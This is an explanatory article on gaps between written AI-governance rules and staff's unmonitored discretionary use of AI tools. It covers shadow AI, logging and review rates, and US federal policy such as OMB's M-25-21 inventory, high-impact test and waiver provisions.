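# Gaps between formal oversight rules and unmonitored discretionary use of AI systems

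## What oversight rules cover and how a use escapes them

An oversight gap in artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the difference between the uses of AI that a rule is meant to govern and the uses that someone with authority sees and checks. Many hospitals, police forces, government departments and companies have written rules on AI. These rules typically require someone to assess a system's risks, keep a record of what it does, or approve it before staff may use it. But staff decide many times a day whether to ask a chatbot a question, what to paste into it and how far to rely on the reply. An organisation can therefore comply with all its written rules while nobody in charge knows what its staff do with AI.

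A formal oversight rule is a written duty attached to an AI system or to a use of one. In 2025, for example, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies, issued a memorandum on their use of AI. For the more consequential uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, document an impact assessment, monitor performance and give people a real opportunity to intervene, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year, according to the law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

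Discretionary use is use that the rules leave to the judgement of the person or body using the system, or do not cover. It is not the same as misuse. Goldsmith and Yang (2024) write in *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI* that an official exercises discretion when the job and its rules permit a range of choices, and abuses it when the decision is unethical or runs against the purposes of the job. A doctor who asks an approved chatbot to shorten a letter is exercising discretion, and this usually does no harm.

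A use is unmonitored when nobody with authority to act on it sees or checks it, even if a record exists. Discretionary use can be monitored, as when a supervisor reads a trainee's chatbot transcripts. A use governed by a strict rule can also go unmonitored. For example, a hospital may require a second clinician to read every discharge note that an AI system drafts, but never find out whether anyone does.

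### Why rules leave discretion

Lawyers and political scientists were debating officials' discretion long before chatbots existed. The American administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis set the terms of the debate in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). Under his broad definition, an official has discretion wherever the effective limits on his power leave him free to choose between courses of action, including doing nothing (recounted in Goldsmith and Yang, 2025, *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*). Because only effective limits count, an official is free in practice to ignore a limit that nobody enforces. On this definition, an employee whose use of AI nobody checks has discretion even where a policy forbids the use.

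Davis wanted to abolish the discretion that officials did not need and to confine, structure and check the rest. In his review of *Discretionary Justice*, the sociologist Albert Reiss (1970) matched each verb to the means Davis relied on. Rule-making confines discretion by setting its outer boundary, as when a hospital forbids staff to calculate drug doses with a chatbot. To structure discretion, Davis relied mainly on openness about how officials reach decisions. Hospital staff might note in a patient's file where AI drafted the text and why. Supervision and review check discretion, which here means that a second person looks at what the first one did. In the passage Reiss quotes, Davis says his goal is the "optimum degree" of confining, structuring and checking for each power, not the maximum.

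In another review of *Discretionary Justice*, the law professor Frank Remington (1969) placed the optimum somewhere on a scale from fixed rule to unlimited discretion. He thought people too often assumed that the two ends were the only choices. He also doubted that legislators want their rules enforced to the letter. The city council of Madison, Wisconsin, worried about vandalism, banned people from public parks after ten at night. When the police chief asked whether he should enforce the ban literally, council members told him to use "common sense". They had written a broad rule and relied on those enforcing it to apply it narrowly. An AI policy that forbids staff to enter "any sensitive information" into a chatbot works in much the same way.

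Reiss objected that Davis never explained how to find the optimum and had no before-and-after studies to show that his reforms made decisions fairer. He suspected that rules create discretion as well as limit it, since an official with many rules can choose which one to apply. Officials also find informal ways around formal procedures. Reiss thought openness was probably the most valuable of Davis's means but perhaps the easiest to defeat, because the judge and lawyers can settle a matter in chambers even when the court sits in public. These complaints are fair. Davis's scheme is useful for sorting remedies, but it offers little evidence about which ones work.

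In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1969) described public employees, such as police officers, teachers and lower-court judges, who deal with citizens all day, work with considerable independence and can greatly affect the people in front of them. They are short of time and information, often work under threat, and face contradictory expectations from the public, so they develop shortcuts. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) argued that employers do not simply remove this discretion because much of the work is too complicated to reduce to instructions, and because people want officials to respond to the individual case with some compassion, as well as to be impartial. He added that discretion sustains the workers' self-regard and their clients' belief that the worker can help them. More rules do not necessarily reduce discretion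 either. Welfare regulations at the time were so "voluminous and contradictory" that staff could apply them only selectively.

Lipsky wrote about public servants with clients, so his theory does not fully apply to, say, a marketing department. But the conditions that produce shortcuts (too much work, tasks that no manual can fully describe, a manager who is elsewhere) are common enough in offices of all kinds, and an employee can start using a chatbot alone in a minute. The employee can also use it for many tasks that nobody named when the organisation approved it. Goldsmith and Yang argue in their 2025 paper that AI moves discretion between levels of an institution rather than simply shrinking or enlarging it, taking it out of routine tasks and leaving more of it in complicated ones. They add that the more closely officials fit decisions to particular circumstances, the less standard those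 decisions become, which matters for monitoring because auditors depend on standard cases.

Davis doubted that law imposed from outside an agency could fix everything, and Havighurst (1972) agreed in his *Foreword* to a journal symposium on Davis's book. Haim (2024) applies the argument to AI in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that statutes and courts change agencies' behaviour only at the margins, while an agency's own guidelines and quality controls do more. His main precedent is the US disability insurance programme, which repeated reforms and court cases failed to improve. However, an agency can usually relax the rules it sets for itself.

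### Six routes out of the rules

A use escapes oversight most simply when the organisation never approved the tool. For example, a ward clerk might paste a patient's discharge summary into a free chatbot on her own phone. AI tools that staff use for work without their employer's approval are usually called shadow AI. Managers may have some reason not to look hard for it, since Lipsky observed that workers' coping methods often go against an agency's policy but keep the agency running.

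Staff can use an approved tool for a new purpose. For example, a hospital might approve a chatbot for drafting letters, and a doctor might then ask it which of two patients should have the last bed. Lipsky describes a similar case in US Veterans Administration hospitals. The rules barred doctors from treating outpatients, except those who needed tests before an expected admission. Doctors put many patients into this exception, but very few of them were ever admitted. When the administration began to allow outpatient care openly, one hospital's new programme took in 148 patients in its first five months. Over the same period, the number under the exception fell from 122 to 73, and 51 patients moved directly from the exception to the programme. Lipsky infers that the doctors had been using the exception to treat people as they thought right. They had recorded all of these patients under an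 approved category. Haim notes that most proposals for holding public algorithms to account rely on static assessments, and an assessment made only once, before deployment, will miss a later change of purpose.

Many rules impose their heavier duties only on uses classified as risky, so a use can also escape those duties through how it is classified. For example, a manager might register a program for sorting referral letters as clerical help, and nobody would assess its risks, although its sorting decides which patients see a specialist first. US federal policy, as quoted in Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, counts a use as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. People can disagree in good faith about whether a sorted list meets that definition, so the manager need not be dishonest.

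A use can escape oversight when the system belongs to another organization. For example, a detective whose force has no face recognition software might ask a friend in the next county's force to run a photograph through that force's system. His own force has no system to approve or list. Any record of the search would be on the other force's server, where his superiors have no reason to look, and the officials who could read it have no authority over him.

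A log, the stored record of who used a system, when, on what and for what stated reason, can exist without anyone reading it. A hospital's server, for example, might store every question that staff put to the chatbot, though no one has opened the file since the system went live. This is why the definition of unmonitored use disregards whether a log exists. Even a log that somebody reads may omit what the reader needs. Goldsmith and Yang cite a Dutch study of subsidy allocation, by Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), in which the computer system recorded social workers' decisions but did not show how much discretion they had used.

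Finally, the organisation can waive the rule or withdraw it. An agency's head of AI might, for example, exempt a fraud-detection model from testing. According to the legal alert *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a US federal agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of the practices required for the agency's high-impact systems. The agency must publish the waiver, track it centrally and report it to OMB, which leaves a record. Withdrawing a rule closes the oversight gap on paper, because no use can fall short of a rule that no longer exists. Measuring the effect then requires comparing current practice with the old rule.

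### The gap as a product

Several of these routes can operate in one organisation at once, and their effects multiply. A use counts as checked only if it falls inside the rule, if the system logs it, and if somebody other than the user then reviews the log. Hence:

Share of uses checked = share inside the rule × share of those logged × share of those logs reviewed

Each share is a fraction of what remained after the previous step, so multiplying them is exact even if the three are not independent. The calculation does assume that reviewers work from a log. An organisation whose supervisors watch people as they work would need another term.

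In a hypothetical hospital, staff use AI 10,000 times a month. The hospital intends its policy to cover every use, but only 6,000 (60%) fall under the rule as written and applied. The rest happen on private phones or for purposes that nobody approved. The system logs 5,400 (90%) of the 6,000 covered uses, and the compliance office reviews 108 (2%) of those logs. The office therefore checks about 1% of all uses, and the other 9,892 make up the oversight gap.

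The hospital could truthfully report that it has an AI policy, that the policy covers most use and that it logs nine in ten covered uses, but a listener would not guess from this that only about 1% of all uses are reviewed. That average also hides how unevenly the checks fall. If the office picks at random, each of the 5,400 logged uses has a one in fifty chance of review. The 4,000 uses outside the rule and the 600 covered uses that left no log have no chance of review, and an employee with something to hide would presumably know this.

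The next table changes one share at a time.

| Change | Inside the rule | Logged | Reviewed | Uses checked per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 90% | 2% | 108 |
| Log every covered use | 60% | 100% | 2% | 120 |
| Bring every use inside the rule | 100% | 90% | 2% | 180 |
| Review one log in ten | 60% | 90% | 10% | 540 |
| Review every log | 60% | 90% | 100% | 5,400 |

Perfect logging would add 12 checks. Perfect logging and perfect coverage together would bring the total to 200, still only 2% of use. Improving logging adds little because it already stands at 90%, while the review rate could rise fiftyfold. A hospital that starts with good reviewers and poor records would gain more from better logging, so the table doesn't show that hospitals should generally choose auditors over software.

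Even the small gains in the table assume that reviewers read more logs as the number of logs grows. Suppose the compliance office can read only 108 logs a month. If the hospital extends the rule to every use, the monthly total rises from 5,400 logs to 9,000, and the review rate falls from 2% to 1.2% because the office still checks 108 uses. Reading all 5,400 current logs at five minutes each would take 450 hours a month, the work of roughly three full-time staff.

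Different remedies act on different parts of the formula. Listing and classifying uses in advance raises the share inside the rule, provided that staff declare what they do and the labels are right. Requiring staff to record use raises the share logged, and audit, meaning an examination of the records by someone other than the user, raises the share reviewed. Legal restriction is harder to place because its effect depends on its form. A statute can bring more uses inside a rule and prevent the institution from waiving it. A prohibition is meant to reduce the number of uses, here 10,000. That number falls if staff obey, but if they move to their own phones, it stays the same and the share inside the rule drops.

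The formula does not count people who check their own work, so trusting the user raises none of the three shares. A defender of relying on users would call this a defect in the formula, because a conscientious doctor reads every draft before she signs it, a far higher rate than 1%. The objection has some force, since the product measures how much an organisation's managers see, which is not enough to infer how much goes wrong. If most of the unchecked uses are to shorten letters, 108 well-chosen reviews may be enough. A compliance office will learn more from 108 reviews if it picks the riskiest logs than if it draws them at random.

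The formula can also overstate an organisation's oversight, because it counts every review as effective. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective piece without new data, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer formally signs off but lacks the practical capacity to judge independently, for example because of too little time, evidence or authority. They argue that a record of such a review may be poor evidence that the organisation could have caught or stopped anything. Counting approvals doesn't help, because a reviewer who approves nearly everything may be checking an excellent system or may not be reading its output. They suggest planting known errors and measuring how many the reviewers find. If the hospital's reviewers found half, its 108 checks would count as about 54 effective ones.

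Proposals for dealing with unmonitored use of AI take four approaches, which are to leave routine use to the user's judgement, list and classify every use in advance, record use and audit the records, or restrict use by law. Their supporters disagree about how much use goes unseen and whether bans reduce unseen use, whether risk labels cover general-purpose tools, whether the user's own review can replace monitoring, whether audits of logs catch and deter misuse, and whether anyone can hold an institution to rules that it can change.

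## The case for leaving routine use to the user's judgement

Some officials and scholars think an organisation should leave routine uses of AI to the people doing the work, who know the task and already answer for the result. US federal policy moved in this direction in April 2025, when OMB replaced an earlier memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Vought, OMB's director, wrote that agencies "must remove unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements that inhibit innovation and responsible adoption", and wanted their risk policies to contain only the "minimum number of requirements necessary to enable the trustworthy and responsible use of AI". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the policy describes agencies' chief AI officers as "change agents". The memorandum keeps heavier duties for high-impact uses, so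 it supports this view only for other uses.

Some of the people who apply the policy go further. An AI leader at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told the department's inspector general that the guidance was an instruction to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). Vought used a similar phrase more narrowly. He told agencies to let "trained and accountable agency officials at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept the risk of a use, and encouraged them to choose officials who are accountable for its results. Under his wording, the head of a VA hospital's records department might accept the risk of a note-drafting tool, but a nurse typing a prompt would not. VA's leaders, by contrast, stressed the responsibility of individual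 users.

In a related argument about city government, Goldsmith and Yang (2024) say that rigid procedures can stop officials from using common sense and so damage public trust. More discretion has usually meant less accountability, but they think AI could ease this trade-off by giving officials better information when they decide and supervisors better information about what officials decided. They therefore want wider discretion together with more monitoring, and their argument does not support unmonitored use.

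### Why trust the user instead of approving each use

A hospital can test a tumour-detection program on its one job before anyone relies on it, but a chatbot has no fixed list of jobs to test. If the hypothetical hospital with 10,000 uses a month spent ten minutes approving each one, the work would take about 1,670 hours a month, or eleven full-time staff. A sensible hospital would approve kinds of use instead. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* lists five common uses in federal agencies: researching a topic, summarising documents, writing a first draft, transcribing or summarising a meeting, and revising a text. A committee could approve all five quickly, but "summarising documents" covers both a canteen menu and a psychiatric history. Finer categories would separate the two, but the list would grow long and staff would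 keep finding uses that are not on it. The user, however, knows which document she is summarising. VA's leaders made a similar point when they compared chat tools to search engines, a comparison that the inspector general rejected.

If nobody can judge the uses of AI in advance, somebody has to judge each result, and the professional who signs it already has that duty. A doctor answers for a discharge note whether she typed it, dictated it to a secretary or copied it from a template. Defenders of this view see no reason to treat a chatbot's draft differently. A hospital that sets rules for the quality of the note also does not have to rewrite them whenever a new tool appears.

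The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, applied much the same reasoning to hiring in August 2026. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* considers an official who independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the AI-assisted work. In OPM's view, these steps "supply the decision's own justification", so the AI output is generally not a principal basis for the decision and the heavier federal duties do not apply. But according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, OPM said that the use becomes high-impact when officials ratify an output without reviewing the underlying record. An official who follows this advice has to open the applicant's file, which uses up some of the time that the AI summary saved.

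Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this part of them. He told FedScoop (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026) that a summary or recommendation about a candidate will probably strongly influence the decision, but the required safeguards don't apply to the tool. His objection is strongest when the official reads the AI summary before the file, because the summary may shape what she looks for there.

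In their own work, the VA's inspectors used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents. They checked the output against the sources and, according to the VA Office of Inspector General, "took full responsibility" for the published text. It would be odd to expect them to seek separate approval for each question. But they used standardised prompts that their peers had reviewed, so they did not rely on individual judgement alone.

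Approval also takes time, and some of the harm from delay falls on people outside the organisation. In OPM's blog post *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*, the agency's chief information officer, Adam Starr, argued that "freezing isn't free". While an agency hesitates, the applicant waits or takes another job and the manager has an unfilled position. Starr blamed the hesitation partly on incentives. An employee who tries AI in hiring risks being accused of misuse, while the benefits of faster hiring go to others in the agency. A committee that approves AI tools presumably faces a similar problem, because its colleagues are far more likely to hear about a harmful tool it approved than a useful one it rejected.

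Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer made the broader claim, in a statement from the White House (2025), that agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". These arguments come from people whose job is to promote adoption, and the figures behind them are weak. Starr's main figure, the 87 days that federal hiring takes on average, covers the whole process, so it does not show how much delay caution about AI causes. The government's target, according to MeriTalk, is 80 days, only a week less.

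Strict approval rules may also fail to prevent the use they delay. Employees who cannot get a chatbot at work may turn to shadow AI, meaning tools their employer has not approved, which Apolitical, a website for public servants, describes as already in use across governments. How often a refusal has this effect is an empirical question, and a ban might still prevent more use than it conceals. Boston's city government responded by giving staff secure, approved tools, so that they have less need of their own. But an employer can log use of an approved tool, so the argument counts against refusing staff a chatbot much more than against monitoring the one they get.

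The last argument concerns workers' privacy. People ask chatbots things they would be embarrassed to ask a manager, such as what a common abbreviation means or how to answer a colleague who has upset them. If managers read every prompt, staff may stop asking, or ask on their phones. Employers do not usually collect employees' scribbled notes, and the National Archives does not count uncirculated rough notes as federal records. It takes a similar view of an AI tool's log that an employee keeps only to refresh her memory, provided that she neither circulates it nor uses it to make decisions. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reported that use for "personal convenience" need not follow retention rules.

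But the National Archives was deciding what agencies must keep, and it expressly set no policy on privacy. Its guidance leaves agencies free to record everything employees do on their work devices. The privacy argument is also much stronger against reading every prompt than against reading a few. An office intrudes far less if it samples one log in fifty, removes the employee's name and opens the full record only when something looks wrong, though staff may still feel watched.

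### What the view requires and assumes

An organisation that trusts its users still needs some rules. Vought expects federal employees to know at least the basics of using AI responsibly, and he points agencies to annual government-wide training. He also gave agencies 270 days to write a policy on acceptable use of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). The policy must include "adequate safeguards and oversight mechanisms", but each agency decides what is adequate.

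OPM's requirements for hiring are more specific. MeriTalk reports that staff may process applicants' data only in tools the agency has authorised, and must document hiring actions and keep them auditable. Applicants the agency finds ineligible can still seek reconsideration through the existing routes. A hospital might similarly forbid staff to put patients' names into unapproved tools and require them to read every draft before signing it. Within those limits, the person who signs the work would be responsible for it.

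This arrangement is safe only if users notice most of the errors that matter and somebody learns of the ones they miss. The first assumption is plausible when the user knows the subject. A doctor who has just examined a patient will probably notice if the draft note lists the wrong symptoms. But people often turn to a chatbot because they do not know the answer or have no time to read the source, which is when they are least able to check the reply. The argument from professional responsibility depends on the user knowing more than whoever approved the tool, and it weakens when the user knows too little to judge the output.

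The second assumption gets less attention, though an organisation cannot test the first without it. Suppose that 200 of the hospital's 10,000 monthly uses contain an error that matters. If users catch 90% of these errors, they miss 20, and if they catch half, they miss 100. Managers would receive five complaints if a quarter of the 20 missed errors came to light, but also if one in twenty of the 100 did. They therefore cannot tell from complaints alone whether users are missing 20 errors or 100. They would have to check some of the work themselves or learn how many errors go unreported. In the VA's hospitals, the inspector general found no AI-specific channel for reporting such errors.

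### Responsibility without a record

Critics object that an organisation cannot enforce responsibility when it has no record of what the responsible person did. Suppose a patient receives the wrong dose after a doctor signs a note that a chatbot drafted. To decide whether she was careless, the hospital would want to know what she asked, what the chatbot answered and what she changed. Apolitical calls this problem a "responsibility gap". The official remains formally accountable, but if she used AI without disclosing it, others will struggle to reconstruct how she reached her decision. The federal exemption for personal logs adds to the difficulty because it depends partly on whether the employee relied on the material in a decision, which often only the employee knows.

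Defenders can reply that professions have long enforced responsibility without watching their members work. A licensing body can suspend a doctor, a patient can complain, and a court can award damages. A patient who sues over a wrong dose has to show that the treatment was careless and harmed him, but usually not who or what drafted the doctor's note. On this view, the signed note is a sufficient record, and a hospital that also stored every prompt would learn little more about whether the doctor did her job.

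I think this is a good reply for a doctor whose patient suffers an obvious injury.

Professional licensing and legal liability work less well for other people and other kinds of harm. Many of the staff who use chatbots, such as clerks and recruiters, have no professional licence, so only their employer can discipline them. Liability is also weaker in the federal government, where an injured person generally has to sue the United States rather than the employee.

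Complaints have a different weakness, because they depend on the person harmed knowing that something went wrong. A patient who gets the wrong dose may well find out, but if an AI summary leaves out a job applicant's qualification, she will probably learn only that she did not get the job. If the tool leaves the same item out of hundreds of summaries, each case that comes to light will look like one official's lapse, and the employer may discipline that official and keep using the tool.

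Goldsmith and Yang borrow the political scientist Mark Bovens's distinction between accountability as a virtue and accountability as a mechanism. The virtue is an official's own commitment to proper standards, and the mechanism lets someone else demand an explanation and impose consequences. Leaving routine use to the user's judgement relies on the virtue, with the mechanism added only when a harm becomes visible enough for someone to complain. Goldsmith and Yang consider oversight after the fact essential wherever officials use AI, and they want systems to capture the data supervisors need for an audit.

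## The case for listing and classifying every use in advance

Auditors and many legislators think that nobody can govern a use of AI without first knowing about it and judging how much harm it could do. They want each organisation to list its uses, sort them by risk and attach heavier duties to the risky ones. In the United States, these auditors include the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and the departments' inspectors general. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) cites the legal scholar Margot Kaminski's finding that AI laws around the world are converging on the regulation of risk.

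A government can hardly form a coherent policy on its own AI if nobody has a full picture of what its agencies are doing, according to Just Security's *Government Use of AI is Expanding*. A list also gives auditors something to check against. In 2026 the inspector general for the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) examined five high-impact AI uses that help the agency choose its workload. ExecutiveGov reports that two had no documented impact assessment and the other three had assessments written under older guidance. If nobody had labelled these uses high-impact, the auditors would not have known that an assessment was missing. Managers relying on users' judgement would probably have learned of a problem only when a taxpayer complained.

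GAO has pressed for more detailed rules. In March 2026 it found that OMB's guidance to agencies did not address all the main privacy risks of AI. According to MeriTalk's *OMB AI Guidance Needs Stronger Privacy Focus, GAO Says*, GAO wanted OMB to give examples of such risks and to explain how agencies should audit AI models that contain sensitive information.

### The inventory and the high-impact test

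US federal agencies list and classify their uses of AI under M-25-21, the 2025 memorandum in which Vought also told them to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. Each agency must publish a yearly inventory of the purposes for which it uses AI and send it to OMB. OMB cannot drop the inventory requirement on its own, because Congress wrote it into statute in 2022.

FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* reports that agencies listed roughly 700 uses in 2023 and 2,133 in 2024. The 2025 total was about 3,600, though part of the rise came from fuller reporting. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which the agency attributed to changes in reporting, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and most basic research are exempt from listing. Each entry records a purpose but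 not how often the AI is used for it, so "drafting letters" might cover ten prompts or a million.

The memorandum covers even very simple systems if they learn from data. Friedler and Selbst give the example of a VA health-risk score for patients that uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method. But the 2022 statute's definition of an AI system, which Vought repeats, excludes any "common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", such as a word processor. An agency might read this as excluding a drafting assistant that comes with its office software.

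The agency then decides which uses are high-impact. Under Vought's definition, a use is high-impact when the system's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
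- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including classified information

Vought also lists fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding on benefits and screening job applicants. But the presumption applies only when the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision, so an AI tool can contribute to a hiring decision or diagnosis without being high-impact.

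The memorandum does not define "principal basis", though its phrase "a principal basis" suggests that a decision can have more than one. Vought adds that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an official's signature does not by itself exempt it. Uses are harder to classify when the official consults the AI output and also reads the file. OPM's 2026 guidance on hiring treats most of these as not high-impact, provided the official actually reviews the evidence.

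Suppose a VA hospital buys a program that ranks referral letters by urgency, and a clerk books appointments in that order. The ranking largely determines who sees a specialist first, so the use is clearly high-impact. If a nurse instead reads every letter and sets her own order before glancing at the ranking, the hospital could reasonably argue that the use is not high-impact. But if the clinic gets busier, she may end up reading only one letter in five. The use would then be high-impact even though the software had not changed, and the hospital would not know unless somebody had watched how she worked. The classification therefore depends partly on the discretionary behaviour that the procedure is meant to control.

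### The duties that follow from the label

A high-impact use brings seven minimum practices with it. Some of them carry qualifying words that leave the agency room to do less.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Room for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for the results expected in real use and plan how to reduce risks | Other test methods allowed if the agency lacks the code, model or data |
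| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, expected benefit, data, effects on rights, costs and an independent review | The agency schedules the reassessments |
| Monitoring | Test the system and have people review it periodically for harmful effects | "Where feasible" |
| Training | Train operators on the particular system and how the agency uses it | The agency decides how often |
| Human oversight | Keep oversight and accountability suited to the use, with a fail-safe | Fail-safe only "when practicable" |
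| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate" |
| User feedback | Let users and the public comment on the use | "Where appropriate" |

The impact assessment comes closest to a second opinion, because someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk, but the reviewer cannot veto that decision.

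None of the seven practices requires an agency to log each use or to read the logs. The monitoring duty covers the system's performance, its harmful effects and changes in the context of use. An agency could probably satisfy it by testing the system every few months, without looking at what any particular employee typed.

An agency has two lawful ways to run a high-impact system without all seven practices. First, its chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would make people's safety or rights less secure overall, or would unacceptably hold up the agency's critical work. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must base it on a written risk assessment of that system and must recertify it every year. Second, the agency can run the system as a pilot, which needs the officer's certification and must be of "limited scale and duration", though Vought sets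 no maximum for either. The agency must let people opt in and out of the pilot when possible, and must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the practices for their high-impact uses. If a use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had met the deadline and reported their answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. VA said it had complied for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, although its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The General Services Administration, which runs federal buildings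 and purchasing, said it had not had to end any use, but its inventory did not label uses by risk, so an outsider could not tell which ones the deadline covered.

The duty to stop therefore seems to have had some effect, at least on paper. It is less clear whether agencies stop using systems they want to keep. The IRS plans to finish its impact assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline, and ExecutiveGov's account mentions no plan to suspend the systems in the meantime.

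### The separate security approval

An agency that has followed all seven practices still needs an authorisation to operate before it can switch the system on. This authorisation is a senior official's formal decision to accept the security and privacy risks of running an information system. Vought says that accepting the risk of an AI use does not replace the authorisation, which agencies grant under an older OMB policy, Circular A-130.

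The authorisation applies to the system, whereas the AI procedure applies to the purpose it is used for. Suppose a federal hospital has authorised a chatbot and assessed it for drafting letters, and a doctor asks it which of two patients should have the last bed. The authorisation is still valid, because the software and the network have not changed, but nobody has assessed the new use. Staff who hear that the IT department has "approved" the chatbot may well assume that this use has been assessed too.

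### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

M-25-21 replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. Friedler and Selbst were struck by how much survived the change of president. The new memorandum keeps the definition of AI, the chief AI officers, the inventory, the idea of minimum practices and the duty to stop. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memorandum, so she has some interest in finding that it lasted, but a comparison of the two texts supports her. The new memorandum merged the "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" categories into a single high-impact category, which covers much the same uses. It dropped election systems and a range of educational uses from the list of uses presumed to qualify.

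The text also shrank from about 14,700 words to 9,700. Friedler and Selbst say they often cannot tell whether a cut was meant to change policy or save space. They are more confident that removing the words "equity" and "bias" narrowed the protection against discrimination. Other cuts matter more for unmonitored use.

Under M-24-10, agencies had to tell people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a refusal of benefits, and offer a human alternative where practicable. M-25-21 requires neither. People can still appeal in many cases, but those who don't know AI was involved are unlikely to complain about it. M-24-10 also required a human review at least once a year and after any significant modification, with new testing in real conditions. Agencies must now review periodically "where feasible", which would make it easier to miss the nurse who has stopped reading the letters.

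Agencies can now decide at a lower level that a use on the presumed list is not high-impact. In 2024 only the chief AI officer could make that decision, based on a documented risk assessment, and had to send OMB the justification and evidence within 30 days. Now "an appropriate agency official" makes it and notifies the chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can reverse the decision and must give it to OMB on request, although the memorandum's table of deadlines also lists such decisions among the items agencies report every year. The agency must still publish a summary of each decision.

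The exemption for pilots is new. M-24-10 excused agencies from the minimum practices when they were only evaluating a product they might buy or running controlled tests, and the exception for controlled tests expressly excluded general use in real-world conditions. According to FedScoop, most of the uses in the 2025 inventory were still in pilots or not yet deployed. Many of those would not be high-impact anyway, so it is unclear how many benefit from the exemption.

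### The dispute over exceptions

A month after M-24-10 appeared, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, praised its safeguards as clear and strong but objected that agencies could too easily avoid them. An agency could waive the practices on grounds the center considered vague, or determine that AI was not a principal basis for a decision. The center noted that a similar test in New York City's law on AI in hiring had left few employers publishing the required audits. Nobody could appeal a chief AI officer's decision. The center also doubted that officials inside an agency would restrain it, since the Department of Homeland Security's own privacy and civil rights watchdogs were understaffed and remote from operations.

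The Brennan Center found it hard to see how a practice meant to reduce risk could increase it. I think it sometimes can. If a hospital has used a reliable sepsis alarm for years, switching it off until someone completes the paperwork could lead to deaths. The other ground for a waiver is more worrying, because a busy agency can describe almost any delay as an unacceptable impediment.

Both openings remain, and pilots are a third. The grounds for a waiver are worded exactly as they were in 2024, and the officer's decision is still final unless the officer revokes it. The principal-basis test also remains, and an agency can now apply it to the listed uses at a lower level. How wide these openings are depends on the agency. For example, the National Law Review reports that the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", and FedScoop found that some agencies used a more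 elaborate process than others to decide whether a use was high-impact.

Defenders of the exceptions can reply that rules without exceptions would stop low-risk work. The Department of the Interior uses AI to detect invasive bullfrogs, and it would gain nothing from an appeals process for the results. If a full assessment took 40 hours, assessing all 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventory would occupy about eighty people for a year, leaving them less time for the few hundred uses that could do serious harm. Vought accordingly tells agencies to keep their precautions "proportionate to the anticipated risk from its intended use".

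This is a convincing defence of having a threshold, but the Brennan Center did not ask for every use to carry the full duties. It wanted exceptions to be rary and OMB to scrutinise them. Against that, defenders can cite Friedler and Selbst, who argue that OMB's single technology office could not oversee thousands of uses and that a health department understands medical software better than OMB does. That explains why agencies should make the first decision, but not why nobody outside should review a sample of their exemptions, which would take far less work. M-24-10 already gave OMB a similar role, since an agency that needed up to a year more to comply had to ask OMB for the extension.

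Canada uses graduated tiers instead of a single threshold. Its federal departments fill in a questionnaire about each automated decision system, and the resulting score places the system in one of four tiers. Duties grow with each tier, and a system in the highest tier needs approval from the Treasury Board, OMB's Canadian counterpart. A department therefore gains less by arguing a system down one tier than a US agency gains by arguing a use out of the high-impact category. But as Friedler and Selbst point out, departments can lower the score by promising mitigation, so they can trade one kind of risk against another.

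### The European version

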